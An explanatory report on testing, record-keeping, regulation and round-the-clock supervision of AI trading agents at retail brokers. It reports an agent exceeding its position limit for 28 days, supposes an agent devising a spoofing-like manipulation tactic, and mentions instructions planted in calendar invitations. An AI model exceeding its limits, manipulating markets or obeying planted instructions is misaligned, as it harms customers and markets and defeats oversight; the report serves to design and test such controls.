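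If the tester freezes the price feed at 11:00:00 and the venue accepts the agent's last purchase at 11:00:48, the time from fault to last order is 48 seconds. If the account then holds $35,000 of funds and a $5,000 purchase is still waiting, the remaining exposure is $40,000, and the stressed loss at the 3% used earlier is $1,200. Testers should report the slowest stop as well as the average, because an average of five seconds can hide one stop that took ten minutes.

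The outsider should pick the trades for the reconstruction test, because the broker could choose ones with tidy records. Using only the receipts and logs, the outsider then has to establish who authorised each trade, which limits applied, what the agent had read and what the venue executed. The test fails if the outsider has to ask the engineer who built the system.

### What a clean record proves

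Suppose every drill succeeds. If each one fails independently with probability p, the chance that n drills all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which failure rate would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a control has no failures in n drills, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is about 5% after 60 drills without a failure and about 1% after 300, though the true rate may be far lower. At a 5% failure rate, a broker that had to stop agents 20 times a year would fail to stop them about once a year.

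One failure in 60 drills raises the upper limit to about 8%. The rule also applies to false stops. A replay of 252 trading days without a false stop is still consistent with a rate of up to about 1.2% a day, or three a year. If an outsider reconstructs all 20 trades in a sample, up to about 15% of the rest could still have inadequate records.

The drills have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. Sixty drills that each freeze the price feed on a quiet morning, all with the same fund, are close to one test repeated sixty times. Testers can vary the time, the fund, the state of the order and the market conditions. They can run 300 tests overnight on a copy of the system, whereas 300 monthly drills on the live system would take 25 years. But the copy may differ from the live system in the setting that fails, so the broker needs to test both. Even a large number of drills can't show how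 the controls would handle a kind of fault that nobody thought to include.

### A study of four trading agents

The most detailed public record of trading agents following their limits comes from a company that sells such agents. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, October 2026) analyses 2,627 closed positions from 12 February to 27 August 2026. Four agents traded mostly crypto perpetual futures, using momentum, reversal, breakout and trend-following strategies. The company simulated 2,144 of the positions against live prices. The other 483, from 21 July onwards, involved real orders on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid.

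Each position had a stop, a loss at which the company's software should close it. Naja and colleagues ran five tests of whether the agents kept to their rules and four of whether the choice of assets explained their results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Did losses stay within the stops? | Yes, for 97.5% of the total loss |
| Did the stops stay the same in calm and volatile markets? | For three agents; the reversal agent used tighter stops in volatile markets |
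| Did agents accept larger losses after losing? | No |
| Did they trade more often after losing? | No |
| Did they hold at most five positions at once? | In 23 of 24 runs |
| Did one or two assets supply the gains? | Partly; each agent's best asset supplied 40–48% of its gains |
| Would the same mix of assets change the agents' ranking? | No |
| Did any result depend on one asset? | The breakout agent's small profit became a loss without Dogecoin or without Solana |
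| Did allowing for the assets traded shrink the gap between the best and worst agents? | No, but the gap was not statistically significant |

Keeping to the rules didn't make an agent profitable. The momentum agent made 57% of the trades and lost an average of 0.043% on each. Even if every loss had stopped exactly at its limit, the agent would still have lost 0.023% per trade. The four agents together earned 0.050% per trade after an assumed fee but before funding payments on perpetual futures, so another 0.05% in costs would have erased the profit.

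All the authors work for the vendor, Hygentra, which also paid for the study. They published the trade data so others can repeat the calculations, and they reported two failures that they could have left out. In the first, the reversal agent held up to seven positions and stayed above its limit of five for 28 days. The paper describes the limit as part of the agent's prompt. A pre-trade check that counted positions would have blocked the sixth, so it is hard to accept the paper's later claim that the limit was "enforced rather than intended".

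The second failure happened during a software migration, when a configuration setting disabled the stops and profit targets from 13 to 25 August. The agents were already trading with real money, and this control was off for 13 of the study's 197 days. The result of the loss test was still a pass. When the software resumed, it recorded old stops at their declared levels, which may make some losses look better contained than they were. A log of acceptable losses is therefore not proof that the control was on. The harmless forbidden order sent each morning tests whether the pre-trade check is working, and a tiny position with a very tight stop could test the stops in the same way.

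Another weakness of the 97.5% figure is that it partly measures how the simulator behaves. Most of the positions were simulated, and a simulator can close a position near its stop without having to find a buyer. The trades also aren't independent, because each agent could hold several positions at once, and from May each agent ran in two parallel copies whose positions often overlapped. Even if the 24 runs were independent, one breach among them would be compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 18%.

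The data also lack the position size for about 89% of the trades. Without it, a customer couldn't calculate an account's daily loss or drawdown to check them against limits like the example's $2,000 and $8,000. Naja and colleagues advise investors to ask a vendor for every closed trade with its size, plus a log of outages and configuration changes. They acknowledge that their own evidence is incomplete by that standard.

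### Studies from outside, and what nobody has tested

Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied crypto investment agents in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, using public blockchain records and interviews with developers but no vendor logs. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm. From more than 1,900 projects labelled as AI, they selected ten investment agents and found that only three actively traded pooled money. Four of the ten had public addresses, but the researchers couldn't tell whether software or a person had started any given trade.

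The study also covers 11 agent treasuries, the pools of assets attached to these projects. The treasuries had gained about $34 million, most of it unrealised, while the 925,323 holders of the projects' own tokens had together lost $191.7 million. These losses provide little evidence about trading controls because the holders owned tokens whose prices rose and fell with enthusiasm for AI, while the treasuries held other assets. The study covers only one boom and bust and relies on trades inferred from daily balances. Its most useful contribution to testing is a proposed standard under which outsiders could verify who or what started each trade, for example from signed records.

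Testers can copy little from academic designs. Xia and colleagues found that researchers rarely specify safety mechanisms in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Wang and Saxena reached a similar conclusion from 15 published designs, none of which described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven of the designs came with code, but none of the code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. In four of the seven, the code lacked a component described in the paper or documentation, such as the "risk agent" of a system called QuantAgent. These are research prototypes that cannot send real orders, so a developer has to build the controls before connecting one to a broker.

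None of these studies involved deliberately breaking a control on a live account. They don't report how long a real stop took from the fault to the last order, how often a monitor stopped an agent that was working properly, or whether an outsider could reconstruct a randomly chosen trade. Wang and Saxena tested halts and fixed loss limits, but in a simulated market. None of the studies tested a retail brokerage service such as Robinhood's. Brokers may have run these tests privately, in which case publishing the results would cost little and be very useful.

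### Yearly reviews required by law

RTS 6 requires investment firms that trade algorithmically to assess and validate their systems every year. The review covers the firm's algorithms and strategies, how it approves them, its business continuity plans, and its compliance with the law. The risk management function writes a report. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the relevant chapter in the UK's retained version of RTS 6, then requires internal audit to examine the report if the firm has such a function. Senior management must approve the report, and the firm must fix any deficiencies it identifies.

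As part of the review, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. That margin may be too small for a fast-growing service. Robinhood's agent accounts rose by about half between July and late September 2026, and at that pace they would double in roughly four months.

The American Market Access Rule requires a broker-dealer to review how well its controls work at least once a year and document the review. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Since neither set of rules covers a customer's private limits, a broker could pass both reviews without testing the example customer's $20,000 limit.

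Regulators have separate expectations for how banks test models. According to *Agent Risk Management*, a personal blog by quintona, American regulators revised theirs in April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. If so, banks can borrow the guidance's methods but can't rely on it to determine which tests an agent needs.

### When to test again

Annual tests are infrequent for software that may get a new model every few months. RTS 6 also requires testing before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, but it was written before language models and doesn't specify whether rewording a prompt counts as a substantial update. A practical approach is to treat a change as substantial if it could alter which orders the agent sends or how they reach the market.

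| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | The full plan, starting with a small sum again when real trading resumes |
| New prompt that affects what the agent trades or how it treats risk | The full plan |
| New tool or source of information | The full plan, with extra fault tests for the new connection |
| Corrected spelling in a prompt | A short set of saved situations; the full plan if the agent's decisions change |
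| Higher limit | Orders on either side of the new limit, then an increase in steps |
| Change to the checks, the monitor or the stop | All forbidden orders, faults and stops, on every route |

The pre-trade check should be tested again when the model changes, even if the check itself stays the same. A new model may send orders that the old one never sent, such as many small sales instead of one large one, and expose a gap that was always there. A new tool is riskier still if it gives the agent a route around the check. Even a calendar tool can be a risk, because outsiders can send invitations containing instructions.

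Ten minor edits to a prompt can also add up to a different strategy, so the broker should compare each new version with the last one that went through the full plan. After a major change, clean drills on the old version count for less, and the 60 or 300 drills may have to start again.

To detect an unannounced model update, the agent's operator can save twenty market situations and run the agent on each one ten times every week. Some variation is normal, but if the agent used to sell in two of the ten runs for a situation and now sells in nine, the operator should return it to paper trading and find out what changed.

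## Giving regulators access and deciding who is responsible

Most of the records and test results described so far stay with the broker. Long before customers could connect an AI agent, regulators set up their own records to detect market abuse. These show in detail what an account ordered but very little about the software that chose the order. The missing information matters when a regulator investigates a suspicious trade or a customer seeks compensation for a loss.

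### What authorities can already see

The main American record is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in shares and listed options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that exchanges and brokers report when an order begins, where it goes, and whether somebody changes, cancels or fills it. The system links these reports, so an investigator can follow the example account's $5,000 purchase from the broker to the exchange. It also gives each customer a code that connects orders placed through different brokers.

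The code can no longer be used to look up a customer's name in CAT, because in January 2026 the SEC approved an amendment that ended the collection of customer details and let the exchanges delete the names, addresses and birth years already there. Investigators have to ask the broker instead, usually through the "electronic blue sheets", a request system from the late 1980s. Blue sheets include the customer's name, address and taxpayer number, but they cover only executed trades.

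On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of CAT from the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, brokers would report substantially the same information as now, and existing duties continue in the meantime. The proposal therefore doesn't seem to add a field for AI agents. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* had reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

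Brokers already mark some orders "ALG", for algorithm, but the mark would probably not identify orders from an AI agent. The CAT NMS Plan's *How should Industry Members populate handling instructions for orders* reserves it for orders that arrive with an instruction to execute them through a trading algorithm, for instance by spreading a purchase over the day. The example agent decides what to buy before its order reaches the broker, so a plain order for 100 shares at up to $50 would probably carry no mark, just as if the customer had typed it.

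Under the European standard RTS 24, trading venues must keep details of every order for at least five years and give them to the national regulator on request. If an algorithm inside an investment firm made the investment decision, the record must identify that algorithm. ESMA has consulted on changes to RTS 24, so firms should check which version is in force. Regulation 2025/416 (European Union, 2025) applies a similar principle to crypto and calls for unique and consistent identifiers where a computer algorithm makes the investment decision.

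The phrase "inside an investment firm" is the weak point. If a broker manages the example account with its own software, the order record identifies that software. If the customer connects an outside agent, the record shows the customer as the client, and the field for the firm's decision-maker is empty. The crypto regulation is worded more broadly, but it isn't clear that it requires a firm to identify a customer's program.

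India comes closest to labelling orders placed by private customers' software. A February 2025 circular from its market regulator, SEBI, requires algorithmic orders sent through a broker's API to carry an identifier from the exchange. The rules have applied to all brokers since April 2026. A customer's own program needs its own registration only if it sends more than ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges. The exchanges' standards provide a generic tag for slower programs. The example agent sends at most 40 orders a day, so its tag would show that a program placed the order but not which one.

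| Question about the $5,000 purchase | US audit trail | EU order records | India's tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which customer placed it? | Yes, by a code | Yes, by a client identifier | Yes, by a client code |
| Did software choose it? | Not reliably | Only if the software is the firm's own | Usually, if it came through a connection for programs |
| Which software? | No | Only the firm's own | Only if somebody registered it |
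| Which model version, under what instruction, and with how much of the budget left? | No | No | No |

The last row contains what an investigator of an AI agent would most want to know. The customer's instruction is needed to tell whether the agent disobeyed it or faithfully carried out a bad order. Unless the budget at the time was recorded, nobody can tell whether the broker's check failed or the trade was within budget. Regulators also need the model version to find other affected accounts. If a new version starts selling funds whenever a headline contains the word "default", a regulator that notices this in one account can't search CAT for others using the same version.

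### Requests, reports or live access

A regulator could get these details by requesting them when needed, collecting them from every broker each day, or connecting directly to the brokers' systems.

| | Records on request | Regular reports | Live access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing example | Blue sheets; EU order records | CAT | None found for retail agents |
| Speed | Days or weeks | Usually the next day | Seconds |
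| Cost | Low until somebody asks | High, because every firm must report everything | Probably highest, because someone has to watch |
| Privacy | Exposes only the accounts under inquiry | Exposes everyone's trades, with or without names | Makes it easy to look at accounts without a reason |
| Trade secrets | Strategies stay with the firm | Complete order data can reveal a strategy | Instructions and strategies are open to view all day |
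| Risk of theft | Many smaller stores | One very large store | A route into every connected broker |

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) shows how expensive regular reporting can become. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million and take in about 14.6 trillion records a year. By 2024 it was recording 154 trillion events a year, and the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million. If the SEC takes over CAT, Congress will provide the money, but the SEC recovers its funding through fees on the exchanges, and the National Law Review expects brokers and their customers to end up paying those fees.

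Adding full agent receipts to such a system could also add a large volume of a different kind of data, some of it personal. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts reached the example's limit of 40 orders, they would produce 6 million receipts a day. With one megabyte of saved articles and instructions per receipt, that is six terabytes a day from a single broker. The articles would be harmless, but the instructions might mention a divorce, an illness or a house purchase.

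CAT no longer has names because of concern about keeping them in one central store. In a February letter, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) lists personal information, cybersecurity and funding among long-standing worries about the system, and recommends that the SEC consider writing its recent limits into a rule. The brokers' trade association, SIFMA (2026), wants to go further. It has asked the SEC to abolish blue sheets for shares and listed options and to build a secure central request system that regulators could use to identify the accounts behind trades CAT has flagged. Brokers would then disclose names only after something looked wrong. SIFMA's members pay for the present arrangements, so they have a financial interest in the outcome, but the design is sensible for agents too.

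Live access is less useful than it seems, because a regulator watching the $8,000 sale of the emerging-markets fund couldn't reverse it, and the broker's own monitor could stop the next order sooner. Permanent access also makes it harder to assign blame if the regulator was watching and did nothing. Live access to a very large trading firm might still be worthwhile during a crisis.

For retail accounts, a mixture of daily reporting and access on request is probably best. The daily report could include a mark showing that an agent chose the order, the agent's identifier, the declared model version and a hash of the authorisation record. The broker would keep the receipts until a regulator asked for them. The hash would let an investigator check that the broker had handed over the original record, without putting the customer's wishes into the central database.

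### An inquiry into one purchase

Suppose the example account holds $12,000 of a thinly traded fund priced at $40. At 10:20 the agent enters three orders to sell 100 shares each, a little above the market price. Other traders see the extra supply and lower their prices. The agent then buys 120 shares at $39.90 and cancels the three sell orders, all within four seconds. It saves 10 cents a share, or $12. The pattern resembles spoofing, which is placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. The gain is trivial in one account, but a thousand accounts with the same agent would gain $12,000 if each made one such trade.

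1. An exchange's surveillance software finds the pattern in CAT. Blue sheets would have shown only the purchase, because they omit cancelled orders.
2. The investigator uses the customer's code to look for similar orders at other brokers.
3. The investigator sends the broker a request for the customer's name and account details.
4. The broker supplies its order records and any messages it has kept. If it also has the authorisation record, the receipts and the risk-budget log, it can show that an agent sent the orders and that no person approved them.
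5. The investigator asks the agent's operator for the instructions, the pages the agent read and the model version. In a formal investigation the SEC can subpoena almost anyone, but a subpoena can't recover a log that an outside developer had no duty to keep.

The investigator then has several possible explanations to separate:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The customer asked the agent to push the price down | The instruction in the operator's log |
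| Somebody planted the idea | A saved web page containing the text |
| The agent arrived at the tactic by itself | The same pattern in other customers' accounts, or in repeated runs on the saved inputs |
| The agent changed its mind for an ordinary reason | A news item or price that reached it between the orders and the cancellations |

The choice has legal consequences because American manipulation cases usually depend on intent. Intent is easy to locate if the customer gave the instruction, but if the agent found the tactic without prompting, it is hard to say whose intent a court should examine. This difficulty doesn't necessarily protect the broker. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Finance Magnates interviewed, says that "the AI did it" is no defence to inadequate surveillance. She also expects that the decisive question in a lawsuit will at first be whether anyone can reconstruct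 what happened.

Here the investigator would get as far as the third step using CAT and the blue sheets. Everything after that depends on which records the broker and the operator chose to keep.

### What the platforms promise

The customer who connects an outside agent falls between several sets of rules. The broker is under supervision but didn't build the agent. The developer built it but may not be a financial firm, and the customer is a private person. The platforms' terms fill this space mostly by assigning the risk to the customer. Finder, a comparison website that earns money from some of the firms it covers, compared the public disclosures of five platforms in the summer of 2026:

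| Service | Losses | Supervision | Records and controls that Finder mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Customer assumes all risk of the agent's trades | Robinhood doesn't control, supervise or audit connected agents | Separate account; alert for each trade; support staff can compare the instruction with what the agent did |
| Public Agents | Customer alone judges whether a strategy is suitable | Customer checks the instructions and approves each agent before it starts | All actions stay inside one brokerage system |
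| SoFi, through Composer | Departures from the strategy's logic are at the client's risk | Composer doesn't monitor individual investments unless it has agreed to in writing | Customer sets the rules and can test them on past data |
| Coinbase for Agents | Customer takes full responsibility | None mentioned | Separate sub-account; caps on capital, assets and trade size |
| Coinbase Advisor | Customer takes full responsibility | A registered adviser with a fiduciary duty; the customer approves every action | Customer's approval before each action |
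| Webull's connection for agents | Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions | Customer verifies orders and watches positions | Agent connects to the main account; no separate sub-account described |

Webull's arrangement exposes the most money, because a mistake can affect all the money in the main account. Coinbase Advisor's terms leave the customer responsible for the trades, even though the service looks the most protective because a fiduciary has to act in the client's interest.

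Only Robinhood's entry mentions comparing the customer's instruction with the agent's actions, which resolving a dispute would require. It isn't obvious how this works for an outside agent. If the customer types "lower the risk" into ChatGPT, Robinhood receives the resulting request to sell a fund but not necessarily the conversation that led to it. The comparison also predates the agents that Robinhood built into its own app in September. For those agents, the company should be able to see both the instruction and the actions.

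A broker can't use disclaimers in its terms to escape the Market Access Rule or its duty to keep records, because American securities law voids any agreement to waive a firm's duties under that law. But those duties have little to do with whether a customer's agent chose sensibly. Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's main conduct rule for brokers dealing with private customers, applies when the broker recommends something. A broker that only carries out an outside agent's order can argue that it made no recommendation.

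The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) replaces cash and securities that are missing when a brokerage firm fails, up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 for cash. It doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or losses from bad advice, though customers may assume it does. If the example customer's broker failed and the $100,000 of funds were missing, SIPC would cover them. If the agent lost $8,000 while the broker stayed in business, SIPC would pay nothing, even if the agent had ignored its instructions.

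### Who may answer for a bad trade

Sophie Gerber, who runs an Australian company that handles regulatory reports for brokers, told Finance Magnates that under current terms an agent's trades are very unlikely to be invalid. After a bad trade, the buyer on the other side will almost always keep the shares, and the dispute is over who should compensate the customer.

Responsibility falls first on the customer. Gerber argues that anyone who gives an agent permission is responsible for its actions as if they had traded themselves. This is fair when the agent did roughly what the customer asked and the market fell. Robinhood told Finance Magnates that customers are solely responsible for both what their agents do and how they are built. It is odd to hold customers responsible for how an agent is built when they only connected a ready-made assistant.

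A broker is most exposed to liability when it fails to do something it promised. Suppose it agreed to refuse every order above $10,000 but let through a $12,000 purchase that fell by 5%. The customer could claim the whole $600 loss. The broker could answer that the agent was free to buy $5,000 of the same fund without approval and would have lost $250 anyway, which leaves $350. Settling even this simple case requires the authorisation record and the receipt. Aristidou expects responsibility to fall on those who have control and can prevent harm, so a broker that could have blocked an order but didn't may be responsible for more than its terms suggest. She also singles out agents that favour products that earn the platform more.

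The agent's developer is the natural party to claim against if the software sent an order twice or ignored a limit it was supposed to pass on. The customer then has to overcome the developer's own terms, and possibly sue a small company in another country. It is also unsettled whether a developer must register with the SEC as an investment adviser or broker, which would impose further duties. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two senior Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, asked the SEC this and twelve other questions, including what liability developers bear and whether using an outside agent changes any of a broker's duties.

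The company that trained the underlying model is usually the least involved in the trade. It may supply the same model to thousands of developers and know nothing about the customer's account. To hold it responsible, the customer would have to show that a defect in the model, rather than bad luck, caused the loss. The company is more involved when somebody connects ChatGPT or Claude directly to a brokerage account, because it then also supplies the agent and probably holds the only complete record of the customer's instruction.

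### Compensation agreed in advance

*Quantifying Trust* proposes settling the question of payment before anything goes wrong. In it, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, describe the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for payments, deposits and claims when someone hires an agent. It treats work such as writing a report differently from work that puts the customer's money at risk. For a report, it is enough to hold the fee in escrow, meaning that a third party keeps it until the work passes inspection. A trading agent needs access to the customer's money before anyone can judge the result, so the standard adds a form of insurance:

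1. The customer and the agent's provider sign an agreement that defines the task, what counts as success or failure, and the deadlines for claims.
2. The customer puts the provider's fee in escrow.
3. An underwriter, a company that accepts risk for payment, sets a premium. It may also require the provider to post collateral.
4. The agent gets access to the money once these conditions are met.
5. If the task succeeds, the provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back. If a covered failure occurs, the underwriter pays the customer and recovers part of the cost from the collateral.

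The premium is the expected loss plus a margin for costs, capital and profit. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a covered failure during the example record's 90 days, and that a failure would cost $6,000 on average. The expected loss is $30, and a 50% margin brings the premium to $45. That is cheap for a $100,000 account, but the 0.5% is invented. Even 60 clean drills can't rule out a rate of 5%, which would raise the expected loss to $300.

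Hua and colleagues leave such estimates to the underwriters. They tested the standard only in a simulation of customers, providers and underwriters that took the risks as inputs, so the results can't show whether anyone can price the risk of a real trading agent. Several of the researchers work at t54.ai and Virtuals, companies that build payment systems for agents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *当AI智能体因幻觉导致你蒙受经济损失时,该如何应对?*, quotes t54's founder, who calls the paper a first step and says more specific risk models are still to come.

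An underwriter can easily recognise a purchase outside the list of twelve funds as a failure, but would find it harder to identify a poor decision about when markets have "turned rough". It would probably cover the first and exclude the second, which may be the more common source of loss. Customers with cover might also give their agents looser instructions, and a deductible would only partly reduce this. The largest problem is that many agents may fail at once. If 10,000 customers use the same model and a faulty update costs each of them $6,000, the underwriter owes $60 million after collecting $450,000 in premiums.

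Still, even without action by a regulator, an underwriter would have a financial reason to demand good records and tested limits, and it could refuse to cover an agent that lacked them.

### Whether agents need new rules

The case against new rules is that existing ones already cover trading, whatever tool is used. In *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance*, Bonabi (2026) points out that customers have connected automated strategies to brokers for decades. The customer decides on the strategy and the broker provides access to the market, and in his view AI only changes how the customer expresses the instruction. He would ask whether a broker can limit the agent's permissions, cope with a model update and reconstruct a trade six months later. In Britain he would rely on existing duties such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail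 customers. Bonabi founded a company that sells compliance software, so he has a commercial interest in better governance.

Bonabi's argument depends on his stated assumption that the investment decision still comes from the client. This is true for a customer who types "buy $200 of Ford shares". But the customer in the example chose an aim, and the agent chose the fund, the amount and the timing. Bonabi accepts that the legal analysis becomes harder as a product moves from carrying out instructions towards advice or discretion, and products are moving in that direction.

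Foster and Sherman disagree. They worry that calling an agent a third-party tool could weaken the protections customers expect from a registered broker, while AI developers remain largely outside securities regulation. They urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which the agency withdrew in 2025, and asked for answers by 31 July. When Finder published its comparison in late August, it had found no public reply from the SEC. The November proposal on CAT concerns who runs and pays for the database.

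FINRA has said more, though not in new rules. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025 and quoted by Lichtenberg, warned that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". The News International reports that FINRA considers agents' multi-step reasoning hard to audit and doubts that general-purpose agents know enough about finance for complex tasks. FINRA describes its rules as technology-neutral and expects firms to supervise these tools under them. That works for an agent the broker provides, but leaves open how a broker should supervise an agent when it has stated in its terms that it doesn't do so.

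Britain has a similar gap. The Mills Review, which the Financial Conduct Authority published in July 2026, discusses how AI agents could steer consumers' financial choices by 2030, but according to Finance Magnates it doesn't deal directly with agents that trade. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has called human review unrealistic at the speed these agents trade.

Sweden gives the clearest example of where supervision ends. Its regulator, Finansinspektionen, is not responsible for supervising agents that private individuals build for themselves, Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* reports. In March 2025, the regulator warned savers that public AI tools have no duty to act in their interest. In a survey by the regulator, one in three people in their twenties said they could imagine basing long-term savings decisions on AI advice.

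Realtid contrasts this with Avanza Sigma, an automated share portfolio from a licensed Swedish broker. Avanza has to check that the service suits the customer, handle complaints and answer for how it manages the money. The service requires at least one million kronor; cheaper licensed services exist, but they invest in funds. Finansinspektionen is preparing to examine financial firms' AI systems under the European Union's AI Act. But the examination may not cover trading agents because, as Aristidou notes, the Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

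The two sides disagree partly because they are talking about different products. Existing duties fit reasonably well when a licensed firm supplies the agent and so controls the software, the account and the records, but they fit badly when the customer brings the agent, because the broker, the developer and the model provider can each blame another. A narrow rule could close much of that gap without regulating AI models. It would require brokers to mark orders that arrive through a connection for agents, enforce the limits they have accepted, and keep the authorisation record and receipts for each order.

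Such a rule would have a drawback besides the extra storage, because customers who find the official connection slow or restrictive can give an agent their password and let it use the ordinary website. The broker would then lose the mark, the separate account and the ability to stop the agent without locking out the customer.

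## Supervising agents around the clock and across borders

An agent can trade whenever a market is open and through any broker that gives it access, but the people responsible for it have to sleep, and most authorities have direct power only in their own country. The regular session for American shares runs 32.5 hours a week, which one employee can cover. Keeping one seat staffed for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about 4.7 if each works 46 weeks a year.

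### Longer trading hours

Five American exchanges (Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X) were due to begin 23-hour share trading on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*. Their trading week runs from 9 pm Sunday to 8 pm Friday, New York time, with an hour's break at 8 pm from Monday to Thursday. The main New York Stock Exchange is keeping its existing hours.

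| Market | Hours a week | People needed per seat |
|---|---|---|
| US shares, regular session | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| US shares, with early and late sessions | 80 | 2.0 |
| US shares, with the new overnight session | 115 | 2.9 |
| Crypto | 168 | 4.2 |

Clearing was the first part of the trading process to extend its hours. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and completes the trade if one of them fails. In June, DTCC (2026) announced that its subsidiary NSCC, which clears American share trades, now operates from Sunday 8 pm to Friday 8 pm and guarantees overnight trades immediately. The guarantee protects traders if a counterparty goes bankrupt, but not if they trade at a bad price.

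Shares already traded overnight on four private venues outside the exchanges. SEC staff found that this trading made up only about 0.9% of share volume but had grown 359% in a year, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026).

An agent can use the new session only if its broker offers it. As of 2 December, Interactive Brokers and TradeStation planned to offer it from the start, while Fidelity was aiming for summer 2027 with slightly shorter hours, Mint reports. Robinhood, Charles Schwab, Webull and Public already offered overnight trading in some shares and ETFs through private venues, but hadn't announced whether customers could use the exchanges' session. The example agent might therefore be able to sell only some of its twelve funds at 3 am.

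Crypto markets never close, but Protos' *World’s biggest clearinghouse didn’t need to XRP to go round the clock* points out that their remaining advantage in trading hours is mostly the weekend. That advantage may also shrink, since Robinhood plans to offer weekend share trading if regulators allow it, according to RedState's *The Closing Bell Just Got a Lot Less Important* (2026).

Night trading also changes when a trading day begins. A purchase at 10 pm on Monday carries Tuesday's date, and the trading day in brokers' reports to the Consolidated Audit Trail now starts at 8 pm instead of midnight. If the broker resets the $2,000 daily loss limit at 8 pm, the agent can lose $2,000 just before the reset and another $2,000 soon after 9 pm. A limit on losses over any 24 hours avoids this.

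### What goes wrong at night and at weekends

With few buyers and sellers, an order can trade far from a fair price. The exchanges will generally reject overnight orders more than 20% above or below a reference price. If the reference price of the emerging-markets fund is $40, the agent could still sell 200 shares at $32 and lose $1,600. The broker should require a much tighter price limit on night orders.

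Prices can also go stale without breaking the one-minute rule for price feeds. At 2 am, a working feed can still show a trade from four hours earlier because nobody has traded since. The check should use current offers to buy and sell, and block purchases when there are none or the gap between them is wide.

Share splits and mergers cause a different problem, because brokers used to update their records while the exchanges were closed. Suppose a fund splits four for one, so that 200 shares at $40 become 800 shares at $10. If the broker updates the price first, the holding appears to fall from $8,000 to $2,000, and the monitor reports a false $6,000 loss. According to Mondaq, new exchange rules reduce this risk by halting trading in a security overnight before any of nine kinds of corporate event and resuming it at 8 am. But neither the customer nor a kill switch can sell the fund during the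 halt.

Brokers have less information at night too. DTCC's *Effective Date of Additional Risk Slices to Support 24x5 Trading* (2026) describes risk figures that the clearing house calculates for its members from 3 am to 11 pm. For the other four hours or so, a broker seems to have to rely on its own calculations.

Weekends are most dangerous for accounts that trade with borrowed money. Fedwire, the main American system for large bank transfers, closes on Friday evening and reopens on Sunday evening, while crypto prices keep moving. In the earlier example, a $5,000 deposit backs a $50,000 perpetual future. If the exchange closes the position when losses reduce the deposit to less than 5% of the position's value, a price fall of about 5.3% on Saturday would trigger the closure. The customer may have plenty of money in the bank but no way to move it in time. Instant payment systems run at weekends,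 but the exchange and both banks have to support them.

The money therefore has to be in place by Friday. Adding $2,500 to the deposit would let the position survive a fall of about 10.5%. The customer could also have the agent reduce the position before the weekend.

### Ways to cover the unstaffed hours

| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in several time zones | At least 4.2 people per seat | A handover can leave out something important |
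| Lower limits when nobody is watching | Some missed trades | Small losses can recur every night |
| Authority that expires unless a person renews it | A regular task for the customer | People renew out of habit |
| No trading outside staffed hours | No response to overnight news | The holdings can still fall |

Staff in New York, London and Singapore could each cover about eight hours without anyone working at night. At each handover, the departing team should pass on any pending orders, the remaining risk budget and any unexplained alarms. Otherwise, each team might dismiss a different warning, when one person who saw all three would have taken them seriously.

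Most employees watch more than one account, however, and the number of alarms may matter more than the number of seats. If one in a thousand of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts triggered an alarm during a night, staff would have 150 alarms to investigate. At ten minutes each, that would take 25 hours, or more than three eight-hour shifts.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) expects using AI to monitor AI to become warranted as the number of agents grows. The article also describes a May 2026 toolkit from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. IOSCO found that some authorities were experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. Such software could sort the 150 alarms by urgency, but the firm remains accountable for any alarm the software wrongly dismisses.

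Lower overnight limits are much cheaper. Between 8 pm and 8 am, the example customer could cap total losses at $500 and each order at $1,000. The $500 should be part of the $2,000 budget, so an agent that has lost $1,700 during the day has only $300 left for the night. Even so, $500 losses on 16 nights would use up the $8,000 drawdown limit.

Limits like these also tend to loosen over time. CFA Institute describes a portfolio that rebalances at 3:07 am with no manager awake. It warns of "governance drift", in which a firm widens a system's limits to avoid interruptions and never tightens them again. If a customer raises the night limit for one eventful evening, the higher limit should expire the next morning.

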